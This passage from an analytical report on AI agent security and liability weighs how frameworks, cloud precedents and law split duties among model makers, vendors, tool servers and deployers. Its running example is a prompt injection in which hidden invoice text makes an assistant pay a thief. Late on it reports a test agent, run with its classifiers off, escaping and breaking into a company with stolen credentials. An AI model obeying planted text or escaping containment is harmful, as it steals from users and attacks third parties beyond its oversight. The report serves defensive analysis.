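This makes sense. If nobody is watching, only controls built beforehand can stop a bad payment. The tests in which most Claude Code users approved a dangerous command also support holding the developer accountable at L2, where a person approves the agent's plan. CoSAI's reasoning is less consistent. It holds users accountable at L0 and L1 because a person starts or approves every operation, but a person also approves the plan at L2.

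The scale also creates an odd incentive, because a firm can gain another party to share the blame by making its system riskier. CoSAI lets organisations classify their own agents. The joinery firm's assistant is at about L2 while the office manager approves each batch of payments. If the firm turns approvals off and lets the assistant pay invoices overnight, the assistant moves to L3 or L4, and at L4 the agentic provider becomes accountable too. The firm would still answer for the limits it set, and a sensible provider would refuse the new duty without some say over the approval setting.

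### The framework against its own rule

CoSAI's detailed tables follow the rule of one accountable party, but other parts of the document do not. Four of these tables divide 17 components and activities among suppliers and customers, and every row lists exactly one accountable party.

A summary matrix sets the five layers against four kinds of cloud service and marks the customer's part as "shared" in 11 of the 20 combinations. CoSAI defines "shared" as both parties having complementary duties, so these entries could still fit the rule if someone divided each layer into separate tasks, as AWS does with updates. Seven other combinations are harder to reconcile with the rule. The matrix marks the layer as "customer-owned", which CoSAI defines as full accountability for the customer with no default controls from the provider, but it also marks the provider's part of the same layer as "provider-managed",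 which means that the provider owns and operates it.

The joint accountability at L4 and L5 contradicts the rule more directly, because both parties are accountable for the same thing, the agent's behaviour. It also applies to the most autonomous agents, where disputes are likely to be worst. A table of the evidence each layer should produce names two accountable parties for three of the five layers, though the two might again be accountable for different parts.

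The duties around tools matter most for the invoice, and the framework assigns them in more than one way. Its list of roles gives the agentic platform provider "primary" responsibility for safety controls on tool execution and the application developer a "supporting" one. Its table for the application layer makes the developer accountable for safety systems and data connections, and gives the agentic provider only a supporting role. The same table marks the end user or organisation as "responsible", the usual label for whoever does the work. Under that table, the joinery firm would build its own payment check while the vendor was accountable for it. That could suit a bank with hundreds of programmers, but not a firm of eight people.

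Another table assigns responsibility for the inputs a model receives. In a finished application, the customer is accountable for what the user enters, and the application developer is accountable for documents the system retrieves. So the vendor is accountable for the thief's invoice if the assistant finds it in the mailbox, but the office manager's firm is accountable if she drags the same file into the chat window. In both cases, she can't see the white text and the vendor's software could remove it.

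### Parties without a role

None of the eight roles is specifically for protocol maintainers or independent operators of tool servers. MCP's maintainers partly fit under agentic platforms and frameworks, because they publish development kits. But the duties of that role, such as sandboxing agents and managing what they remember between steps, belong to a company that runs or sells a product. A project that publishes a free specification has no contract with the joinery firm and no obvious reason to send it evidence. Under CoSAI's framework, each developer who used the kit would probably be responsible for addressing OX Security's complaint about MCP's local transport, which was reportedly Anthropic's view too.

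Tool servers are an even worse fit. A mail server that returns invoices could count as a data provider, but a payment server takes actions. CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for plugins and data connections, which at least gives the joinery firm someone to call and vendors a reason to be selective about what they connect. This does not cover the volunteer who wrote a WhatsApp server or the bank. The bank may be the last party able to stop the payment, but the table has no row for its limits.

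CoSAI covers threats to protocols and tool servers in a separate paper on MCP. Its host, the standards body OASIS Open (2026), announced the paper in January. The framework advises readers to check its assignments against the threats in that paper. This should help an organisation notice if nobody is watching for changed tool descriptions, but it then has to find someone to do so.

Frontier Model Forum guidance includes tool providers and third parties such as merchants in its division of duties, but gives them very little to do. It describes tool providers only as those who supply tools for others to integrate, and suggests that third parties may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do. It says more about developers, who should anticipate how others will use their models and keep working on injection defences, and about deployers, who can use sandboxes, narrow permissions, monitoring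 and, where appropriate, audit logs. The Forum warns that the security of MCP's permission controls depends on disciplined implementation and not on the protocol alone, but it doesn't say who is responsible if that discipline is missing.

### An owner who cannot pass it on

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) appeared on 22 June, less than a month after CoSAI's framework. The alliance, an industry body for cloud security, already had a matrix of 247 control objectives for AI, which are security goals that somebody has to meet. The matrix divides them among five roles in the supply chain:

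- the cloud service provider
- the model provider
- the orchestrated service provider, broadly a company that combines models with other services
- the application provider
- the AI customer

The alliance designed that matrix for AI services in general. Agents add difficulties such as memory that persists between tasks, tools that belong to other organisations and sub-agents that do part of an agent's work. The new model therefore maps the controls onto ten layers of an agent system and identifies duties that the older matrix missed. The alliance's companion paper, *AI Agents* (2026), describes the layers.

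Its most distinctive idea is the Agent Owner, who has "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". The owner can pay others to build and run safeguards, but must still answer for what the agent does. If the joinery firm's assistant passes the invoices to a specialised payment agent, which uses a third agent to look up account numbers, accountability still traces back to the assistant's owner.

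Having one Agent Owner avoids the problem in the chatbot example, where four parties each answer for a part and nobody answers for the whole. Someone harmed by an agent can start with its owner. But this conflicts with CoSAI's sliding scale. Under the alliance's model, an agent that pays invoices overnight has one Agent Owner however autonomous it is, whereas CoSAI's scale largely moves accountability for the agent's behaviour to the companies that built it.

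A fixed owner is better for giving victims and investigators a single contact, but if the aim is to get safeguards built, it makes more sense to hold accountable the party that can build them. For an overnight payment run, that is mostly the vendor. The joinery firm is the most likely Agent Owner because it deployed the assistant, but it has the least technical control in the chain. The alliance's division of the 247 controls could make up for this if the owner can demand those controls from its suppliers.

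### The invoice under each division

Suppose a vendor sells the joinery firm a finished assistant that it built on a cloud platform using another company's model. The assistant runs overnight at L4, and the white text leads it to pay the thief. The written divisions would assign the duties roughly as follows.

| Source | White text misleads the model | The assistant can pay an unfamiliar account | The payment as a whole |
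|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Microsoft filters inputs on its platform; its customer mitigates the remaining risk | Its customer | Its customer, for how it applies AI |
| CoSAI | Model provider for the weakness; vendor for checking inputs | Vendor for the guardrail; firm for the payment rules | Vendor and agentic provider, jointly |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Whichever of the five roles has the relevant control | Whichever of the five roles has the relevant control | The Agent Owner |
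| Frontier Model Forum | Model developer, with help from the other layers | Deployer, and the user who grants permissions | No single party |

In the Microsoft row, if the assistant runs on Microsoft's platform, Microsoft's customer is the vendor, not the joinery firm. The firm's duties depend on a second document, between the firm and the vendor, which may divide them differently or not exist. A cloud model describes two parties, but an agent may involve five or six, connected by separate contracts. Analysts at SiliconANGLE similarly argue that cloud computing divided responsibility by layers of infrastructure, whereas agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, partners and customers. They therefore want a shared model of accountability for the decisions that the whole chain produces.

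All four divisions leave the firm with some duty over permissions, as the cloud model always did. They differ most in the last column, the one the firm's owner will care about after the theft.

### What a written division can do

A list of names is most useful in the first hours after an incident, when someone has to ask the bank to recall the payment, cancel the assistant's token, and keep the records that show which invoice caused the problem. If the firm and its vendor have agreed beforehand who will do each task, they don't have to negotiate while the thief is still taking money. CoSAI recommends assigning detection, containment and repair separately and rehearsing them with suppliers.

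Dividing duties in writing can also improve contracts. CoSAI lists evidence that a customer should request from a provider. For an agentic provider, this includes documents on how the agent behaves and how a person can override it, and an independent auditor's report on the provider's security controls. For agents at L4 and L5, CoSAI calls for testing the emergency stop every month or after each deployment. The joinery firm could ask for the latest test result before it signs. Even drawing up the list of duties can help, because the firm may discover that it is supposed to maintain a list of approved suppliers and that the vendor's product has nowhere to enter one.

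These benefits are plausible, but CoSAI offers no measurements of them. Its statement that clear accountability "eliminates finger-pointing" is a hope, since parties can also argue about what a document means, and CoSAI's own tables leave room for such arguments. The plan also requires considerable work. It runs for more than a year and includes a committee, with an executive sponsor and a lead for each layer, that would occupy six of the joinery firm's eight employees. A large bank can insist that a vendor accept a particular duty, but a small firm usually has to take the vendor's standard terms or go elsewhere. The secure defaults of shared fate therefore probably help small firms more than a better table of duties would.

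A written division of duties is also not enforceable on its own. CoSAI says its framework "does not define consequences for accountability failures" and leaves enforcement, liability and remedies to law, contracts and each organisation's own policies. If the vendor agrees to be accountable for checking new payees and then never builds the check, the framework lets everyone quickly identify the vendor as the responsible party. Whether the firm gets its money back still depends on the contract and the courts.

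## Whether parties use the safeguards left to them

Leaving safeguards to the people who build and run agent systems is reasonable if most of them put those safeguards in place. OX Security and others who want safeguards built into shared components expect that many won't. Cloud computing has a longer record on this question than agent systems do.

### Capital One

In 2019, a former Amazon engineer, Paige Thompson, stole data on about 100 million Americans and 6 million Canadians from Capital One, a bank that kept the data on AWS. A machine rented from AWS can get temporary credentials by sending a request to the metadata service, at an internal address that outsiders can't reach. But Capital One had misconfigured a firewall, which let Thompson make the firewall send requests for her, a technique called server-side request forgery (SSRF). The firewall was a confused deputy, much like the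 joinery firm's assistant.

The customer was formally responsible for the firewall and its permissions. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* quotes a letter in which Stephen Schmidt, AWS's chief security officer, blamed the firewall and permissions that were "likely broader than intended". According to Banking Dive, he also argued that only customers really know what they intended to do with their resources.

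Capital One's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined the bank $80 million. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) found that the bank had not properly assessed the risks before moving to the cloud in about 2015. It also found that the bank's internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses and that its board failed to act effectively on some that the auditors did raise. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings.

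Capital One had auditors, a regulator and plenty of money, so its failure is hard to attribute to a lack of resources. Burnson (2022) reports that Thompson built a tool to search for misconfigured AWS accounts and broke into those of more than 30 customers, so the mistake was not unique to Capital One. We can't calculate a failure rate, however, without knowing how many accounts the tool checked.

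Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren wrote to the FTC that Amazon "shares some responsibility" because it knew, or should have known, about SSRF, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a summary from Wyden's office. CRN reports their claim that Google had included mandatory protection since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017. AWS called the letter baseless and said the attacker could have used other methods once she was inside. I don't think these positions exclude each other. Capital One neglected its own duties, and AWS could have made such neglect less harmful for all its customers at once.

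AWS eventually did so in November 2019, when it released a second version of the metadata service that responds only to programs that have first obtained a secret token. Most forged requests can't complete that step. According to the Fedora Project's *Register EC2 Cloud Images with IMDSv2-only AMI flag*, AWS recommended the new version but did not require it. In November 2023, AWS made the new version the default for machines launched through its console's quick-start menu, and it planned to do the same for newly released machine types in mid-2024 (AWS, 2023). In March 2024, it added a setting that made the new version the default for a whole account, but customers had to turn it on themselves (AWS, 2024).

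More than four years passed between the theft and the first of these defaults. AWS staff explained the slow pace by saying that the requests come from customers' own software, which must support the new version before anyone can turn off the old one (InfoQ, 2023). Enforcing the new version across an account does not change machines that already allow the old one, according to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*. The maintainers of MCP's development kits would face the same difficulty if a stricter default broke existing tool servers.

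Tool servers can have the same weakness as Capital One's firewall. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes a July 2026 automated scan that flagged 29 of 414 servers for server-side request forgery (SSRF).

### Open storage and stolen passwords

Amazon's customers are also responsible for securing the data they keep in its storage service, as Finextra noted after the Capital One theft. The service keeps files in containers called buckets, which were private by default, but many customers accidentally made theirs public. In 2017, for example, a researcher found records on about 198 million American voters in a bucket that Deep Root Analytics, a political data company, had left open.

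In November 2018, Amazon added a setting that blocks public access to a bucket regardless of its other settings. In April 2023, it began turning this block on by default for all new buckets, but left existing buckets unchanged. The original private default had evidently been too easy to override by accident. A customer who wants a new bucket to be public now has to remove the block and then grant access.

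Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, left login security largely to its customers. In 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to enter customers' accounts. Mandiant, the security company that investigated with Snowflake, traced the passwords to malware on computers outside Snowflake's systems. Some of the passwords were several years old and still worked. The affected accounts did not require a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Snowflake and Mandiant warned roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. The thieves took AT&T's call and text records for nearly all its mobile customers.

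Customers could have prevented this by requiring the second factor, but Snowflake had not made that easy. It did not give administrators a simple way to require one for everyone in their organisation until July 2024, after the thefts. From October 2024, Snowflake required a second factor by default for people using new accounts, and that December it announced plans to end password-only logins.

These cases are a good argument against relying only on a written division of responsibility. In each, the customer had a duty and a way to reduce the risk, and the provider later took on part of the work. But people remember these cases because they went wrong. Snowflake had nearly 10,000 customers, so the 165 were under 2%. That figure understates how many had weak logins, because a customer without a second factor was safe unless someone had stolen a password.

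### How many tool servers lack a login

Unlike the cloud cases, scans of tool servers can show what share of the systems examined lack a safeguard. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these scans. The researchers looked for MCP servers using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for Internet-connected systems, and confirmed that 7,973 were live by sending each an opening message. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without credentials.

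Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. One was a company's customer database with more than 5,000 internal records, which the operator had left open by mistake. So although 40.55% is a decent estimate of the share of publicly indexed servers without a login, it is a poor estimate of the share that put anyone's data at risk. The search also misses servers on private networks, which may be better protected.

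In Padilla's scan, a more alarming 91.8% of the 414 audited servers lacked OAuth. Padilla at one point wrongly calls these servers "unauthenticated", though some used API keys or other tokens. The only run that counted servers needing no credential at all found 106 out of 464, or about 23%. The audit also excluded servers that rejected every probe, which are probably among the best protected. I would use Zhou and colleagues' figure instead.

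The most useful comparison for the argument about defaults is much smaller. Smithery hosts tool servers as well as listing them, and it puts a login in front of the servers it hosts. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, compared these with servers from the official registry:

| Where the server ran | Reachable servers | Required a login | Open | Connection failed |
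|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smithery | 56 | 53 | 0 | 3 |
| Elsewhere | 20 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

We would expect this if a platform's default matters more than each developer's diligence. But developers choose where to host their servers, and Sohail points out that those who choose Smithery may be more likely to set up a login anyway. The login also prevents gateway operators without credentials from checking a server's tool descriptions for planted instructions, and 63 of the 76 reachable servers were closed to such checks.

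### Permissions, upkeep and optional labels

Excessive permissions seem to be more common than missing logins. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public tool servers that connect agents to databases. The setup instructions for 207 of them (81.5%) called for more access than the operations in their code appeared to need. One server's instructions recommended a superuser account, which can do anything in the database, although its code only read three tables. Forty-six servers (18.1%) had working credentials written into the code or its accompanying files.

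The study covers instructions and code, not live systems. A careful deployer can ignore the instructions and create an account with less access. Some servers let the model write its own database queries, so their code may not show everything they are meant to do. Still, a small firm is likely to copy the instructions, and in most of these projects that would give the agent more access than it needs.

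*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) provides evidence on upkeep. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the official registry's locally installed npm packages and tried to start each one once, without credentials. Only 195 (48.8%) completed the opening exchange, while 150 (37.5%) failed, 53 needed credentials and two were unavailable. Of 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers, 16 (66.7%) worked, so studies of well-known servers make upkeep look better than it is.

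A server that won't start may have been abandoned, or it may have had a temporary fault during its only test. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) similarly found that about half of the projects listed in six directories were valid. Dead entries waste people's time, but servers that still run and no longer get security fixes are more dangerous, and neither study's headline figure counts them separately.

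I think Afsar's sample also contains the best evidence on optional duties. The servers that started offered 2,766 tools, and none of the tool definitions had a fatal formatting error. MCP also has safety annotations, which are optional hints about whether a tool can delete data. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. Developers followed the formatting rules because breaking them would quickly break their software, but most left out the annotations, which they could do without noticing any difference. The all-or-nothing pattern suggests that many never considered the hints, perhaps because their starting template left them out.

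*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) contrasts Android, where the operating system enforces permissions for every app, with MCP, where each server's developer has to write the authorisation checks. Some developers write none, and many have the server check once and reuse the result for later requests. The NSA says many implementations log little or nothing, but it gives no figures.

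Raw counts from automated scanners need particular care. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a scan of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, that produced 680 findings. Automatic sorting classed 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because the scanner had flagged privileges that OpenClaw grants on purpose. Security vendors' totals, including OX Security's estimate of 200,000 exposed servers, are weaker evidence than a hand-checked sample.

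### Defaults that fail too

A protection that is on by default can still be removed, by mistake or by choice. OpenClaw is meant to run on its user's own device, with a gateway that accepts connections only from that device. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports from March 2026 of about 500,000 copies exposed to the Internet. It attributes the exposure to configuration mistakes, cloud hosting and users' deliberate choices. The count is second-hand, but the reasons are plausible, since an assistant is more convenient when its user can reach it from anywhere. Claude Desktop's approval requests have the same weakness, since users can choose "Always Allow".

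Servers can also implement a protection badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. On 81 of them, an attacker could weaken or skip the step that makes a stolen login code useless. These were the servers the researchers could test with their own accounts, after they had set aside 316 with strict corporate access controls, so the result can't be generalized to all servers that use OAuth. Still, counting the servers that require a login overstates how many are secure.

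There is also evidence that some implementers adopt safeguards before they are required to. Nearly 60% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' scan required some credential, although MCP makes authorisation optional. Some of the rest may not have needed one. The Fedora Project, whose volunteers prepare a version of Linux, proposed setting its cloud images to require AWS's safer metadata service before AWS made that the general default.

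### What would settle it

The evidence lacks a measurement of the same kind of system before and after a protection becomes the default. Google has published something close to this for logins. In 2021, it automatically enrolled more than 150 million accounts in two-step verification, and it later reported that compromises among those users had fallen by 50%. Google picked accounts that were ready for the change, and other defences may have improved over the same period, so the default may not account for the whole drop. Even so, a drop that large is hard to explain if most of those users had already been protecting themselves well.

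Tool servers would allow a cleaner test. Padilla recommends that MCP's development kits turn on OAuth for web servers unless the developer explicitly disables it. If the maintainers did this, researchers could repeat Zhou and colleagues' search and compare servers built with the old and new kits. They would need to count how many developers disabled the login, check by hand whether the servers without one held private data, and test whether the logins worked. If the share of servers without a login fell from 40% to 5%, and those left were mostly weather services and demonstrations, that would be strong evidence that developers had been leaving out the login through inattention. If a third of developers turned it off, or the new logins had the same flaws as the old ones, the case for a shared default would be much weaker.

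Scans like these can't reach the hosts and deployers, which have most of the duties for consent and permissions. Outsiders can't tell how many assistants ask before making a payment, or how many firms have limited their assistants' spending. The companies that make the hosts could find out. For example, the joinery firm's vendor could count how many of its customers have entered a supplier list. It could also require the list during setup for half of its new customers and compare how many false invoices each half pays.

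## Who pays when an agent does harm

The joinery firm's vendor is more likely to run that comparison, and to act on the result, if it has to pay for some of the false invoices. Liability can therefore encourage safeguards as well as compensate victims, provided that whoever pays could have prevented the loss.

### The cheapest preventer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in The Costs of Accidents (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. This usually means placing the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it for the least money. That party will then take a precaution if it costs less than the harm.

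Suppose a shared development kit has a fault that costs each of 10,000 deployers $300 on average, or $3 million in total. The maintainer could fix it once for $200,000, or the deployers could each spend $500 working around it, $5 million in total. If deployers bear their own losses, none will spend $500 to save $300, so the fault stays. If the maintainer has to pay for the harm, it will spend $200,000 to avoid a $3 million bill. The deployers could in theory fund the fix themselves for $20 each, but somebody would have to collect from 10,000 firms, and each firm would do better by letting the others pay.

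The rule works poorly when both sides need to take precautions. Suppose the repair removes only half the harm. Suppose also that each deployer can spend $50 to keep a list of approved suppliers, and that the list works better once the repair is in place.

| Who takes care | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Deployers only | $0.5 million | $2.4 million | $2.9 million |
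| Maintainer only | $0.2 million | $1.5 million | $1.7 million |
| Both | $0.7 million | $0.3 million | $1.0 million |

If the maintainer pays for all the harm, it makes the repair, but the deployers have no financial reason to keep a list, and the total cost is $1.7 million. If the deployers pay for all the harm, they keep their lists but the maintainer doesn't make the repair, and the total cost is $2.9 million. The economist Steven Shavell showed in the 1980s that a negligence rule can do better. Under this rule, the maintainer makes the repair because it pays only if it fails to do so. The remaining losses fall on the deployers, who each spend $50 on a list to save $120. Making the maintainer liable regardless of fault also works if deployers who neglect their lists can't recover their losses.

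Both rules work only if a court can tell what reasonable care would have been. That is hard to judge for a faulty kit, and harder for a model that resists 99.5% of attacks.

The rule also fails if the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply is a volunteer. A maintainer with $20,000 in the bank can't lose more than that, so the threat of a $3 million judgment won't get them to spend $200,000 on prevention. Shavell called such parties "judgment proof". The maintainer would more likely delete the project, and 10,000 deployers would have to replace it.

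It may be better for liability to fall on the companies that build the volunteer's code into products. If 20 vendors served the 10,000 deployers, each vendor would face $150,000 in expected claims, and any two of them would save money by splitting the cost of the repair.

### The EU AI Act: duties without compensation

The EU's AI Act sets out what companies must do before any harm occurs, and regulators can fine those that don't comply. It doesn't give the victim of an agent's bad payment a claim for damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

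The Act sets duties for three kinds of party. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems, meaning finished products for sensitive uses, must manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, and protect the system against attack. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign competent people to oversee it.

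Only the first set of duties applies so far. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by FPF, a privacy think tank, the rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, though older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

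Even then, the rules probably won't apply to the invoice assistant. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Paying a small firm's suppliers is not one of the listed high-risk uses.

Suppose, though, that a similar firm in Dublin starts using its assistant to rank job applicants. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on all the duties of a provider if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one. The original vendor must then hand over documentation, explain known failures and give the firm technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. One sentence in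 the vendor's terms could therefore leave a firm of eight people to meet a provider's duties without the vendor's help.

Article 25 will also require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its model, tools and components, covering the information and access the provider needs. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule. Anyone who publishes tools or components, other than general-purpose models, under an open-source licence is exempt. This exemption would cover the volunteer with a WhatsApp server and probably MCP's development kits.

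Some responsibilities under the EU's AI Act are still unassigned. In June, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, found that a company that slightly retrains a general-purpose model does not become the provider of a new model, and that neither the Act nor the existing guidelines identify who must ensure that the change complies.

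### Product liability: a claim for some victims

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) entitles victims to compensation without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive continues to govern older products. (Many summaries still give the original date of 9 December, which the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed.)

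Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Suppose a family in Dublin buys an assistant to tidy up its photo storage. The seller has built in a volunteer's free, open-source storage connector, and a bug in the connector deletes ten years of photos that have no backup. The volunteer owes nothing, because the directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The seller is liable for the whole loss, including the part caused by the volunteer's code.

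If the connector came from a commercial supplier, the family could claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide it between themselves. Neither company could use its terms of sale to avoid liability to the family. However, a small software supplier can agree in advance with the company using its component that the company won't seek repayment from it.

The result may change if the family found the connector online and attached it themselves. A manufacturer is liable for components whose connection it authorised or consented to, and making a connection technically possible does not count as consent. The volunteer is exempt, and the company can argue that the connector was outside its control. The family would then have to show that the assistant itself was defective, perhaps because it deleted files without asking. When deciding this, courts must consider the foreseeable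 effects of other products used with the assistant.

This matters for MCP because its purpose is to let people connect tools that the host's maker has never heard of. It also creates an awkward incentive not to vet connectors, since a company that presents a selection of vetted connectors as part of its product may be liable for them, while one that accepts any connector without vetting may not be. MCP's specification is probably not a product under the directive, which does not treat information as one.

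The directive is fairly generous to victims of attacks. If an assistant is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, its manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a thief exploited the weakness by planting text. A warning in the manual is not enough to make an unsafe product safe. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant has to show only that one was likely. Manufacturers can escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, but this defence looks weak for prompt injection, because developers measure it and publish the results. It is much less clear how much resistance to injection the public is entitled to expect.

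Even a firm in Dublin couldn't recover the stolen invoice money under these rules. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of non-professional data. Stolen money is a pure economic loss, which the directive leaves to other law. The directive also excludes privacy violations, so the user whose WhatsApp messages leaked would have to use data protection law.

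### Singapore, the United States and Air Canada

Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Under it, organisations should limit an agent's access and autonomy before deployment, make named people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users their responsibilities. The framework is voluntary and creates no new right to compensation, but an organisation that ignores it may still be liable under Singapore's ordinary law for harm its agent causes.

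In the United States, much of the relevant law comes from the states. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A defendant can still argue that its system didn't cause the loss or that another party was more at fault. The law therefore removes one defense for every layer but doesn't determine which one is liable. Nearly every state has also adopted a uniform law on electronic transactions, under which software can form a contract for its user even if no person reviewed the deal.

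In the best-known ruling, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada in February 2024 to pay Jake Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had misinformed him. In 2022, just after his grandmother died, the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

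The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned bad information rather than an action such as a payment. Making the deployer pay is still sensible when its agent harms a customer. But it does very little for the joinery firm, which is both the deployer and the victim, so the firm still bears the loss.

Few court cases involve AI agents that take actions. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) bases his account of American law on four cases: two about social media, one about a chatbot and one about software that screens job applicants. He writes that the court in the last case, Mobley v. Workday, held a company liable for its AI agent. This overstates the 2024 ruling, which only allowed the claim to proceed. The "agent" in that ruling was Workday itself, acting for the employers that used its software. Amazon's lawsuit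 against Perplexity, filed in November 2025, involves a shopping agent, but the dispute is over whether the agent may use customers' Amazon accounts, not who pays for a bad purchase.

### What contracts do with the invoice

No statute clearly covers the theft, so the joinery firm would look at its contracts. Suppose the thief took £20,000. The firm pays its software vendor £60 a month, and the vendor pays a model developer and a cloud platform.

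Suppliers of business software usually cap their liability. AWS's customer agreement has long limited it to what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months, and model developers such as OpenAI have used similar caps in their business terms. If the vendor's terms include a similar cap, the firm can recover at most £720, and only if it shows that the vendor broke a promise. In England, courts can strike down an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms, but a lawsuit might cost more than the firm lost.

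The firm has no contract with the model developer, and English courts rarely award damages for a purely financial loss caused by a stranger's carelessness. The firm would recover even less from whoever wrote a free tool server. Many small tool servers use the MIT licence, as MCP's code did when Anthropic first released it. That licence provides software "as is" and disclaims all liability.

So the contracts leave nearly all of the £20,000 with the party with the least technical control. This roughly reverses Calabresi's rule, at least for safeguards that the vendor could have built once for all its customers. A larger deployer might negotiate a higher cap or a specific promise that no payment will go to an unlisted account.

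The firm may have its best chance of recovering its money from the banks. Since October 2024, UK rules have required banks to reimburse up to £85,000 per claim when a fraudster tricks an individual, charity or very small business into making a bank transfer. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. A firm of eight people can qualify if its turnover or balance sheet is small enough, but a bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent.

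The rules apply when a fraudster deceives the customer. If the office manager approved the payments on her screen, she has a good argument that the thief deceived her. If the assistant paid overnight, the thief deceived only software, and the bank could argue that the rules don't apply. The manager's approval might help the firm more by supporting a claim than by serving as a check on the invoices.

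These rules are better than the contracts at making those who could have prevented the harm pay for it. The receiving bank never dealt with the assistant, but it let the thief open an account and could have noticed eleven payments from a single joinery firm.

### Competing proposals

Legal scholars mostly agree that no single party should pay for everything, but they disagree about what should determine each party's share. Reed and colleagues, writing about regulated businesses such as banks, would allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. They would keep the business that uses the agent primarily responsible. They also explain that this business may not know about a risk because suppliers keep information confidential, suppliers may not realise they have created the risk, or the risk may appear only when several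 components interact. These reasons weaken the case for making the business primarily responsible, unless the law also gives it a way to get the information. Microsoft, which supplies models and agent platforms, funded the research, though the views are the researchers' own.

Hilbert places more responsibility on the people who design the system. He divides the system into five layers: the choice of what a model learns to optimise, training, deployment, the user's prompt, and supervision afterwards. People make deliberate choices at each layer, and he would grade their responsibility by how specific those choices were and how foreseeable the harm was.

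This works well when one choice stands out. In a case Hilbert mentions, operators ran a cybersecurity agent with its safety classifiers turned off to measure its capabilities. The agent escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into an unrelated company, in a campaign of about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days. The victim had no contract with anyone involved and no chance to take precautions, so under both the economic rule and Hilbert's, the people who turned off the classifiers are responsible.

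The invoice case is harder for Hilbert because only the thief intended the harm. The developer chose to release a model that sometimes follows planted text, the vendor chose to connect it to a bank account without checking payees, and the manager typed a single sentence. Hilbert's test would probably assign the vendor the largest share of responsibility, since its omission was the most specific, but the test doesn't produce a percentage. He acknowledges that dividing responsibility among many contributors is one of four gaps that need reform. The others are the difficulty of proving fault when nobody can follow a model's inner workings, damage that appears only once a system is in use, and remedies that arrive too slowly.

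*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) relies more on rules about agents' access to platforms than on damages. In its economic model, a user, an agent's provider and a platform each decide how much to invest before they know how they will split the gains. If the platform can exclude any agent, users and providers invest too little in agents, because the platform could later block the agents or demand a larger share of the gains. If users have an unconditional right to bring an agent onto the platform, the agent's provider invests too little in safety, because some of the harm falls on the platform and on strangers.

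Zhang and Xu propose certifying agents. A bank could refuse an uncertified agent, but could not refuse a certified one merely because it is automated. To qualify, an agent would need the user's explicit authorisation, records that others can audit, and a way for the user to withdraw access. This would give even a provider too small to pay damages a reason to build safeguards before anyone loses money. Their simulations favour this arrangement, but the numbers are illustrative and don't come from real disputes.

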